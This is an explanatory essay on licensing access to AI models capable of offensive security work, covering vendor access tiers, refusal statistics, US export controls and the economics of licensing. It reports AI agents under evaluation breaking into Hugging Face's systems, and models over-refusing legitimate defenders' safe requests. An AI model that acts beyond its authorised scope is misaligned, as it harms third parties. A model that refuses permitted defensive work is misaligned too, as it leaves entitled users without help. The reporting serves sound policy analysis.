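# Would Licensing Access to AI-Enabled Security Work Protect the Public or Entrench Incumbents?

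## Security testing, AI models and the kinds of licence

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Companies and governments pay for these tests because criminals look for the same weaknesses. As of 2026, some AI models can do much of this work. They can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or configuration that an attacker could use, and write exploits, which are code or procedures that use those flaws. The makers of the strongest models reserve the least restricted versions for security teams they have vetted. A government could go further and allow only licensed practitioners to use these versions. This might protect the public from careless testers and criminals, but it might also protect established testing firms from competitors.

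### One request, two senders

PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, once had a flaw catalogued as CVE-2016-5399. One of its functions handled errors badly, so a crafted file could make PHP write data outside the memory it was meant to use. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses this flaw to distinguish three kinds of help that an AI model can give. An analysis explains the flaw, a proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw is real by crashing PHP, and an exploit gives its user control of the server.

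Suppose two people ask a model for a working exploit. One is a tester hired by a retailer to check whether its old servers are still exposed. The tester knows that managers pay for upgrades once they have seen their own server broken into. The other person wants to steal the retailer's customer records. Both can make the request in the same words and use the same program. Security specialists call this dual-use work.

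The wording of a request carries some information. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade requests by how much of an attack the answer would complete. A request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little. Adding "write an exploit for them" makes the contribution meaningful, and also asking the model to find exposed targets on the internet and run the exploit against them automates nearly the whole attack. The last request is alarming whoever sends it, but the second is ordinary work for a tester, and Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless.

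Asking users to state their purpose does not solve the problem, because a criminal can claim to be a tester. Models also handle such claims poorly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a student competition in which every participant was a legitimate defender. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Those models date from 2024, but Saebo and colleagues found little improvement in November 2026. They tested five models with requests that began with short introductions, such as "I'm carrying out a penetration test for a client". The introductions barely changed the behaviour of three models, but made one less likely to help with safe requests and another more likely to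 help with risky ones.

Most makers of closed models, whose parameters stay with the company, respond by blocking both senders. Five of the seven closed models Saebo and colleagues tested refused every request for an exploit, and they also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests the researchers classed as safe. The three open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission, refused almost nothing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked leading models to help with the defence, but the models refused critical parts of the work, so the staff switched to open-weight ones.

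Nearly all the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came from filters that the companies run around the model or from an automatic switch to a different model. A company that knows something about its customers can loosen these filters for some and not for others. OpenAI already sets stricter limits for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Companies also offer cyber-permissive models, which are models or model settings that refuse fewer dual-use security requests. One example is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) describes as available only under restricted access. An access programme is a company's procedure for vetting the users of such a model. Under a licence, a public authority would judge the user instead of, or as well as, the company.

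### Who breaks in with permission

Several kinds of people do legitimate security work, and permission takes a different form for each. A testing firm works under a contract that lists the systems it may attack. An in-house red team consists of employees who attack their employer's systems. Bug bounty hunters are mostly freelancers, and their permission comes from rules that a company publishes when it invites strangers to report flaws for a reward. Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, need to reproduce a reported flaw in their own code before they can be sure they have fixed it.

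Academic researchers build attack tools and usually run them in isolated laboratories. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 15 AI hacking prototypes from the research literature. All ran in sandboxes or virtual machines, and researchers had released code or other materials for ten of them. Publishing generic attack tools is normal in this field, but researchers who find a specific flaw customarily tell the software's maker first. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, gives the maker 90 days to issue a fix and then normally waits another 30 before publishing the details.

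These groups all work with the consent of whoever owns the system. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses consent to distinguish commercial red teams from hackers-for-hire, who break into systems for a paying customer. The two may use similar tools and methods. Consent is given in a contract or a published policy, outside the conversation with the model. The study also illustrates that the visible part of this market is one-sided, since it approached 294 organisations and interviewed 18 but did not reach any hackers-for-hire.

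Legitimate security testers have adopted AI mainly for routine work. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, a survey by an international body that accredits testing firms, found that 47% of organisations use AI to write reports and 44% use it to scan for vulnerabilities. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a second CREST survey, of 26 firms that imitate particular real attackers, chiefly for financial companies. Of these firms, 81% use AI beyond experiments, but none of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy lets AI run tests on its own.

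The models can do much more than that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run, without human help and by routes the designers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable, because AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-6 Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in tests on real systems, solving 86 of 226 challenges against 34, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular.

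Regulated firms are therefore unlikely to be keeping people in charge mainly because the models lack skill. In the survey that Pogorelec reports, 68% of firms ranked control over the scope of a test among their top three delivery risks, and the same share named the confidentiality of client data. An agent that moves from the client's server to someone else's is acting outside the client's consent.

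### The ladder of controls

People use "licence" for several arrangements. The four that matter here differ in what is checked, whom the check excludes, and what happens to those who ignore it.

| Control | What somebody checks | Who stays out | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity | People who will not give their real name | A fine for failing to register or for false details |
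| Certification | Skill, by examination or audit | Nobody, as far as the law goes | Loss of the credential |
| Permit | Identity, criminal record and the reason for wanting the item | People with a disqualifying record or no accepted reason | Loss of the permit; seizure and prosecution for holding the item without one |
| Occupational licence | Skill, by training, examination or experience, and often character too | Everyone without the required qualifications, including skilled people who learned another way | Suspension or loss of the licence; a fine or prosecution for working without one |

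Official names are a poor guide to the type of control. The "shotgun certificate" that British police issue is a permit in these terms, because the holder needs it to own the gun lawfully and the police grant it mainly to prevent misuse. The order of the controls is also rough, since certification takes more effort than registration but testers can lawfully work without it.

CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing is a form of certification. CREST presents it as assurance that a firm uses AI in a controlled, authorised and supervised way. Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that the first group had ten firms. Clients may still hire a firm without the accreditation. However, a voluntary credential can become something close to a licence if the people who control a necessary tool begin to require it. Anthropic's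 *Cyber Verification Program* does not require testing credentials, but accepts them as one of several forms of evidence.

Private versions of the permit also exist. Happe and Cito note that sellers of commercial software for controlling compromised machines, such as Cobalt Strike, often check a buyer's background, while comparable open-source tools are free to all. Linder and colleagues suggest a graduated scheme for AI models, in which users who pass stricter checks get access to more permissive models. The checks would range from basic registration to identity checks like those banks make on their customers. These identity checks need not include an exam in security testing.

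Two hypothetical applicants show how the kind of licence affects who qualifies. A self-taught bug bounty hunter with a clean record would be able to register and would probably get a permit, but an occupational licence that required two years' supervised work at a testing firm would exclude her, however skilled she was. A tester with a fraud conviction might hold every certificate in the field and still be refused a permit.

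Lawmakers would also have to decide whom a licensing law binds. It could bar unlicensed people from doing security testing, with or without AI, or it could bar AI companies from supplying a cyber-permissive model to anyone without a licence. The second version is narrower and probably easier to enforce for closed models, because a few companies run them. It would do little to restrict the use of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

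### Licensing a user and approving a model

Governments might also control AI models before release, which people debating AI regulation can easily confuse with licensing users. Approval depends on what a model can do. OpenAI has a company rule of this type, which rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The customer's identity and qualifications don't affect the rating. A government that made a similar threshold law would be approving models rather than licensing users.

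Approving or refusing a model affects hired testers and criminals alike, unless the approval carries conditions. A user licence leaves the model's abilities unchanged and restricts who may use them. A government could combine the two by approving a model on condition that its maker supplies the permissive setting only to licensed users. However, the two kinds of licence require different evidence. AISI's result, obtained with safeguards off, is strong evidence about what a model can do, but it does not show whether an examination or a background check would identify the people who should have access.

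### Incompetence and misuse

A licence might aim at either of two harms, the first of which is incompetent work. A careless tester may crash a client's payment system, leak its data, or miss a serious flaw and leave the client believing its systems are safe. The client bears most of this loss. It chose the tester, can write protections into the contract, and can sue, although it may struggle to judge the quality of a test that found nothing.

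The second harm is deliberate misuse, where somebody uses a cyber-permissive model to attack a hospital or a retailer. The victims have no contract with the attacker and no say in who gets access to the model. Checks against one harm do little against the other. A skilled criminal can pass an examination, and a criminal-record check will admit an honest beginner who could accidentally delete a client's database. Anyone who proposes a licence therefore has to say which harm it is meant to prevent, because that determines what the authority should check.

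As testers hand more of their work to autonomous agents, poor supervision may harm third parties more often. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation of AI agents rather than a criminal campaign, and it still harmed a third party. More frequent harm of this kind would give the public a larger stake in testers' competence than it had when a bad test mostly hurt the client who bought it.

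### Who else might gain

Licensing rules also change who earns what. Incumbents, the people and firms already established in a market, often have more influence over the rules than would-be entrants. They can use that influence for rent-seeking, which means pursuing income through rules that limit competition instead of through better or cheaper work. For example, established testing firms might lobby for a law that requires every new tester to first spend five years at a licensed firm but exempts existing testers, an arrangement known as grandfathering. If the five years don't improve the quality of tests, the firms gain cheap staff and fewer rivals at their clients' expense.

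A regulator is captured when those it regulates control it in practice, if not in law. For example, a licensing board where owners of testing firms hold most of the seats might reject a start-up that wants to sell AI-run tests at a tenth of the usual price, for reasons the board has never applied to its members' own firms. Rent-seeking can succeed without capture if the legislature itself writes the restrictive rule, and a captured board can do harm even under a law passed with good intentions.

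The dispute over licensing is therefore about whether requiring a licence for AI-enabled security work would reduce the harm done by incompetent or malicious users, and whether it would raise incumbents' incomes by keeping out people who could have done the work safely. It could do both. A licence might keep some dangerous people away from the strongest models while licensed firms raised their prices and smaller organisations went without testing. The choice would then depend on the size of each effect, and on whether a less restrictive form of regulation could provide most of the protection with less burden on newcomers.

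## How companies and governments decide who may use these models

As of December 2026, the companies that make cyber-permissive models decide most applications for access, under rules they write themselves. The US government helps decide who gets the most powerful ones. In June it briefly required an export licence for two of Anthropic's models, which led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone.

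### From invitations to applications

OpenAI began piloting its access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent misuse had been getting in the way of honest work. Individuals who proved their identity met fewer refusals, while security teams that wanted a more permissive model had to ask to join an invitation-only group.

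At first, Anthropic itself chose who could use its model Claude Mythos Preview, instead of releasing it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In April, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

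In June Anthropic added about 150 more partners. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack might affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible if the aim is to fix the most widely used software first. But it leaves out independent testers, however skilled, because they don't own such code. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such tools.

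Meanwhile, OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individuals sent a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. Users who passed further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. In its announcement, also called *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

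OpenAI and Anthropic now sort applicants into tiers. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, and Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October. Anthropic grandfathered Glasswing members into its highest tier without new approval for the models then available, while new applicants for that tier face an in-depth review.

Google makes competing models but is also a partner in Glasswing. Like Amazon and Microsoft, it sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Customers who buy access this way must still pass Anthropic's vetting to get the looser filters.

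### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the filters on Anthropic's models by an amount that depends on the tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
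| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

To get Defense Access, applicants mainly have to prove who they are and describe their work. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Organisations must also attest that they use some security measures, such as multi-factor authentication. These matter because an attacker who stole an approved account would also get its looser filters.

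Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. An in-house red team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must then supply testing certifications, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. To check for consent, Anthropic also requires the team to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

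Testing firms follow one of two routes.

| An established firm needs any one of these, in its own name | A smaller firm with none of those needs all of these |
|---|---|
| Authority to assign CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws | Business registration at least one year old |
| Full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams | Public information about its testing services |
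| A recent CVE credit, which means public credit for a catalogued flaw | At least two testers with offensive security certifications |
| An accreditation such as CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme or the US FedRAMP scheme for cloud assessors | A redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

Neither route guarantees approval, but the easier one is open to some newcomers, because one recent CVE credit is enough and a talented tester might earn one quickly. A firm that has spent years doing good confidential work, however, may have no public credits. CREST's accreditation also matters more than its voluntary status suggests, because it replaces the entire longer list.

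The limits on users restrict large firms more than small ones. A consultancy with 200 testers could give access to at most 75 of them, and every administrator of its account also counts toward that limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, it loses access in every workspace until it has 75 users or fewer.

Approval for a tier covers security work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm that tests other people's systems therefore needs a separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. Usually, the firm's own staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. Firms cannot yet get approval for a product that lets clients prompt the model themselves. Anthropic treats serving clients without approval as grounds for removal.

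Some possible reasons for refusal have little to do with an applicant's skill or honesty. In October Anthropic listed an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A competent firm could do nothing about some of these concerns if they arose from the country where it operates.

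A refused applicant may apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a successful applicant's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The company therefore writes the policy, decides whether a user has broken it and imposes the penalty.

### OpenAI's two tiers

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most security teams. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has removed some individual users' access to Blue after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee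 that they would regain access.

Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. When OpenAI launched the tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it offered both of them to approved individuals as well as organisations. By December OpenAI no longer took individual applications for Red, although some individuals may hold it as an exception. A company can change such a rule by editing a web page, even while a freelance bug bounty hunter is preparing an application.

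The bar for approval matters more as new models appear. Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red access reduces them on GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. Even organisations with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newer specialist model.

OpenAI asks about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the work it wants to do, but publishes no list of proofs like Anthropic's. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is hard to reconcile with April's promise of objective criteria, because two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a small firm that tests the security of dental practices strengthens the ecosystem.

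OpenAI's rules on client work are also less clear than Anthropic's. Users may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. They may not share their access with customers or use Daybreak in "customer-facing workflows", and OpenAI directs firms that need to do so to a separate partner programme. A testing firm might be unsure whether selling a report to a client counts as a customer-facing workflow.

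### What approval changes

OpenAI measured how much access affects refusals by counting how often each model responded to a set of requests for sensitive work, such as getting past a login without credentials or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

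Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters that OpenAI runs around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also learned in training to refuse highly dual-use requests, and it kept refusing them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. In one example, OpenAI asked for a tool to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies, which an attacker can use to take over someone's logged-in accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber offered a method, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue.

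These figures overstate the effect on a tester's ordinary week because OpenAI chose more sensitive requests. Blue is meant for work such as malware analysis and checking patches, which these requests do not cover. A completed request may also have received a poor answer. The figures date from August, before the GPT-6 models that each tier now includes.

The specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. It also did worse on a harder exploit-writing test under the standard step limit. For a tester whose work includes the sensitive requests, Red's main benefit is therefore access to a model that will fulfill them. Without Red, the tester has to write the exploit by hand or use another provider's less restricted model.

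### A two-person firm applies

A new firm might consist of two experienced testers who left their employer six months ago, hold recognised certifications, and have finished three jobs for satisfied clients.

They can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access now and could get an answer in two days. That access would help them check whether a reported flaw is real, but it does not cover the penetration tests they sell. For Red Team Access, they meet three of the four conditions for a smaller firm, but their business registration is six months short of the required year. Their certificates and their clients' praise do not count towards this requirement.

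The firm can also use the route for established firms, regardless of its age, if it finds a new flaw in a widely used program and earns a CVE credit in its own name. A credit that one founder earned at the old employer would not count. The two founders would still have to attest to background checks, organisation-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic. After approval, they would also need permission for client work. Waiting six months would satisfy the age rule, but until then they would compete against firms that already had the better tool.

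Their former employer, if it has CREST accreditation, can use that as proof and apply at once, even if the two founders were its best testers. A plausible purpose of the age rule is to slow down criminals, who can cheaply register a company and put up a convincing website. But the rule is crude, because a patient criminal can also wait a year.

The founders cannot apply to OpenAI for Red as individuals, but their firm can apply as a business. OpenAI's published rules set no minimum age for a firm and require no particular certificate, so the firm isn't excluded outright. But OpenAI doesn't state what would be enough to qualify or how long a decision will take. The founders can tell from Anthropic's rules that they would fail and what would fix it, but they would have to apply to OpenAI to find out whether it would accept them.

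### The government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other users received it, and would work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who got it early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered.

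Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This does not rule out all licensing. The clause concerns models, so it does not address a licence for the people who use them. It also governs only how section 3 is read, so it does not change officials' powers under other laws.

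Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong filters, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters, to selected Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable's filters. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy of his letter, in which he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

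The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. According to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its account,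 but its finding about weaker models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and Lutnick's letter contained nothing comparable for them to examine.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organisations he named in an annex to a second letter and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Glasswing earlier in the month. In Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026), a source said more than 100 firms had access to Mythos 5 after the second letter. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

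The controls on both models ended on 30 June. DW reported that Lutnick removed them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

The legal basis for this was uncertain. Lutnick relied on export-control law, including a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had consistently held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress also questioned Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier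 Model Export Controls* (2026).

The government reportedly kept choosing users after the controls ended. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, in a story that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve companies' releases, which leaves open whether it chooses their first customers.

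In August, neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework itself was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system for models. Even so, a place on the list was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

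Anthropic also works with the government to review every application for Specialized Access, one of three tiers in the company's own programme. The other two tiers have no joint review.

### How close this comes to a licence

Red Team Access resembles an occupational licence. Applicants need qualifications or a record of work, and their organisations must run background checks. Approval covers a defined range of work, holders may not pass it on, and Anthropic can suspend it. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are closer to a permit for individuals, because approval depends mainly on the applicant's identity and reason for wanting access.

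Testers without approval face a much lighter penalty than they would under a licensing law. A tester whom both companies refuse loses only a tool, and may still lawfully test a client's systems by hand or with an open-weight model. The loss becomes more serious as the tool does more of the job. If clients come to expect tests that only a cyber-permissive model can carry out at a competitive price, a refusal could put a firm out of business even though its work would still be legal.

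Approval for Red or for Anthropic's two higher tiers also belongs to an organisation, whereas an occupational licence usually belongs to a person. A tester who leaves an approved firm loses that access, which is a reason to stay even if the pay is poor. Approval at one AI company doesn't count at the other, so a firm has to qualify with each separately.

Company access programs differ most from a licensing law in the rights they give applicants. A licensing law would normally set the criteria in advance, require the authority to give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal to a tribunal or court. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own criteria and can change them when they like. Neither offers an independent appeal in its published rules, only a chance to apply again. Competition makes up for some of this, because a firm that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI.

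That remedy does not work against the government, whose approvals in June covered models from both companies. A firm missing from the trusted-partner list might not know what the criteria were. It also could not sue under the executive order, because section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable against the United States. It would have to find grounds in another law, as the customer who challenged the export controls tried to do.

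When Anthropic objected to those controls, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was asking for legal protection for companies that release models, but the two founders have no such protection when they apply to use one.

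## The case that licensing would protect the public

As of December 2026, no government appears to have proposed requiring a licence for offensive security work that uses AI. Supporters of licensing therefore have to base much of their case on economists' studies of other professions and on proposals to regulate related kinds of security work.

### The nearest proposals

The British government has come closest to licensing security research. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computers, even for research that would help their owners, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to amend it. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, researchers would gain a legal defence only if they were British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4%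 of the country's nearly 70,000 skilled cybersecurity workers.

For those 300, accreditation would work like a licence because it would lift part of a general ban. But the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, and the plans did not address whether a scan by an AI agent would count as personal work.

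*An Accreditation Model for Private Sector Offensive Cyber Operations*, by a fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, goes further. It proposes that Britain license private firms to spy on hostile hackers' servers and, with government approval, disrupt them. The scheme would copy CHECK, which requires security clearance for every tester, professional qualifications, mandatory reporting and random quality checks. Although the proposal isn't about AI and the targets would not consent, a licence for users of cyber-permissive models could have similar conditions.

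Most American proposals would regulate AI companies instead. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that all ten bills it examined regulate developers, not researchers. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for independent oversight of models before release. Anthropic has proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models and mandatory safety testing of powerful ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026).

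### Harm to people outside the contract

In June 2024 a Russian ransomware group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, which provides pathology services to south London's major public hospitals. According to RUSI, the attack forced hospitals to cancel more than 800 operations and led to a national appeal for blood donors. The patients had no say in Synnovis's security and no realistic chance of getting compensation from Qilin. The argument for licensing is that people should need a public authority's approval to use a tool that makes such attacks easier.

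Careless testers can also harm outsiders. Suppose a tester can save $1,000 by letting an AI agent run unsupervised overnight, with a 1 in 200 chance that the agent breaks into another company's servers and does $1 million of damage. On average, the shortcut costs outsiders $5,000, five times what it saves. But the tester and the client may prefer it if they can share the $1,000 and expect somebody else to bear the damage.

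The threat of a lawsuit may not deter these testers. The injured company would have to find out who broke in and prove fault. Even if the company always succeeded, a tester with $50,000 in assets could lose no more than that. The tester's expected cost from the shortcut would then be only $250, so taking it would still be profitable. A licensing law could require testers to supervise their agents and carry enough insurance to compensate outsiders. Insurers would have a reason to charge careless testers more.

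James Cooper and William Kovacic of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a general argument of this kind about doctors and lawyers, quoted in Svorny's *Beyond Medical Licensure*. They told a committee that nobody seriously disputes the need for some professional regulation where there are "large information asymmetries and serious spillover effects". An information asymmetry exists when a seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the work, and spillovers are harms to outsiders. Their statement supports some form of regulation, but not necessarily licensing.

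### How poor tests can drive out good ones

When a penetration test finds nothing, clients often can't tell whether the test was good. Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* to show how such ignorance can ruin a market. Owners know whether their car is a bad one, or "lemon", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

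In Akerlof's simplest model, no cars are sold. Each car has a quality *x* between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. Its owner values it at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so both would gain from a sale. But at a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with a quality of *p* or less will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is *p*/2. Buyers value the average car at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so they don't buy. At prices above 2, all owners will sell, but buyers value the average car at only 1.5.

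The same can happen with penetration tests. Suppose a good test is worth $20,000 to a client and costs the tester $14,000 to carry out, while a poor one is worth $4,000 and costs $2,000. If half the tests on offer are good and clients cannot tell which, they will offer at most the average value, $12,000. Good testers would lose $2,000 at that price, so they leave. Clients realise that only poor testers remain and offer no more than $4,000. If a licence excluded the poor testers, clients could safely offer between $14,000 and $20,000, and the good testers would return.

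| Situation | Tests sold | Total value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clients can recognise quality | 50 good, 50 poor | $400,000 |
| Clients cannot recognise quality and there is no licence | 50 poor | $100,000 |
| A licence excludes poor testers | 50 good | $300,000 |

The licensing exam would not have to be perfect. Good testers will stay if clients offer at least $14,000, which clients will do if 62.5% of testers are good. An exam that failed 20 of the 50 poor testers and none of the good ones would be enough. But an exam that failed the same share of both groups would leave average quality unchanged, and the good testers would still leave. Evidence is needed to determine whether real exams distinguish the two groups well enough.

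In this example, the licence would also stop some clients from knowingly buying a cheap, poor test that would gain them $2,000. A reliable certificate would let good testers charge more without taking that option away. Supporters of a licence can reply that poor tests may also harm outsiders. If the average poor test did more than $2,000 of damage to other people, the public would be better off without it, even if the client was content.

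Akerlof listed licensing as a remedy for uncertain quality, along with guarantees and brand names. A penetration test is difficult to guarantee, because criminals may later break in through a flaw that did not exist on the day of the test. Brand names are more practical, but they favour firms that have had time to build a reputation, and Akerlof warned that private institutions that deal with uncertain quality can concentrate power. A public licence might therefore help some newcomers, because a two-person firm could pass an exam in its first month instead of spending years becoming well known.

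This argument supports a licence to sell security tests, whatever tools the tester uses. If the law required a licence only to use cyber-permissive models, unskilled testers could still sell tests done without them. Clients would then benefit only if they treated that licence as a sign of quality.

### How high to set the standard

In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland examined minimum quality standards as a possible solution to Akerlof's problem. He found that they make society better off in a number of cases, although they are not generally the best possible solution. But a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

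A variation on the example shows why. Suppose the poor testers have left the market, and 50 good testers and 50 average ones remain. An average tester's test is worth $12,000 and costs $7,000 to perform. Clients who cannot tell the testers apart will pay up to $16,000, so all 100 can cover their costs, and the tests create a total gain of $550,000. If the good testers write the standard and exclude the average ones, clients will pay up to $20,000. The profit on a good test can then rise from $2,000 to $6,000, but the total gain falls to $300,000. Someone who accepts Leland's theory thus has reason to support licensing but oppose a licensing board run by testers.

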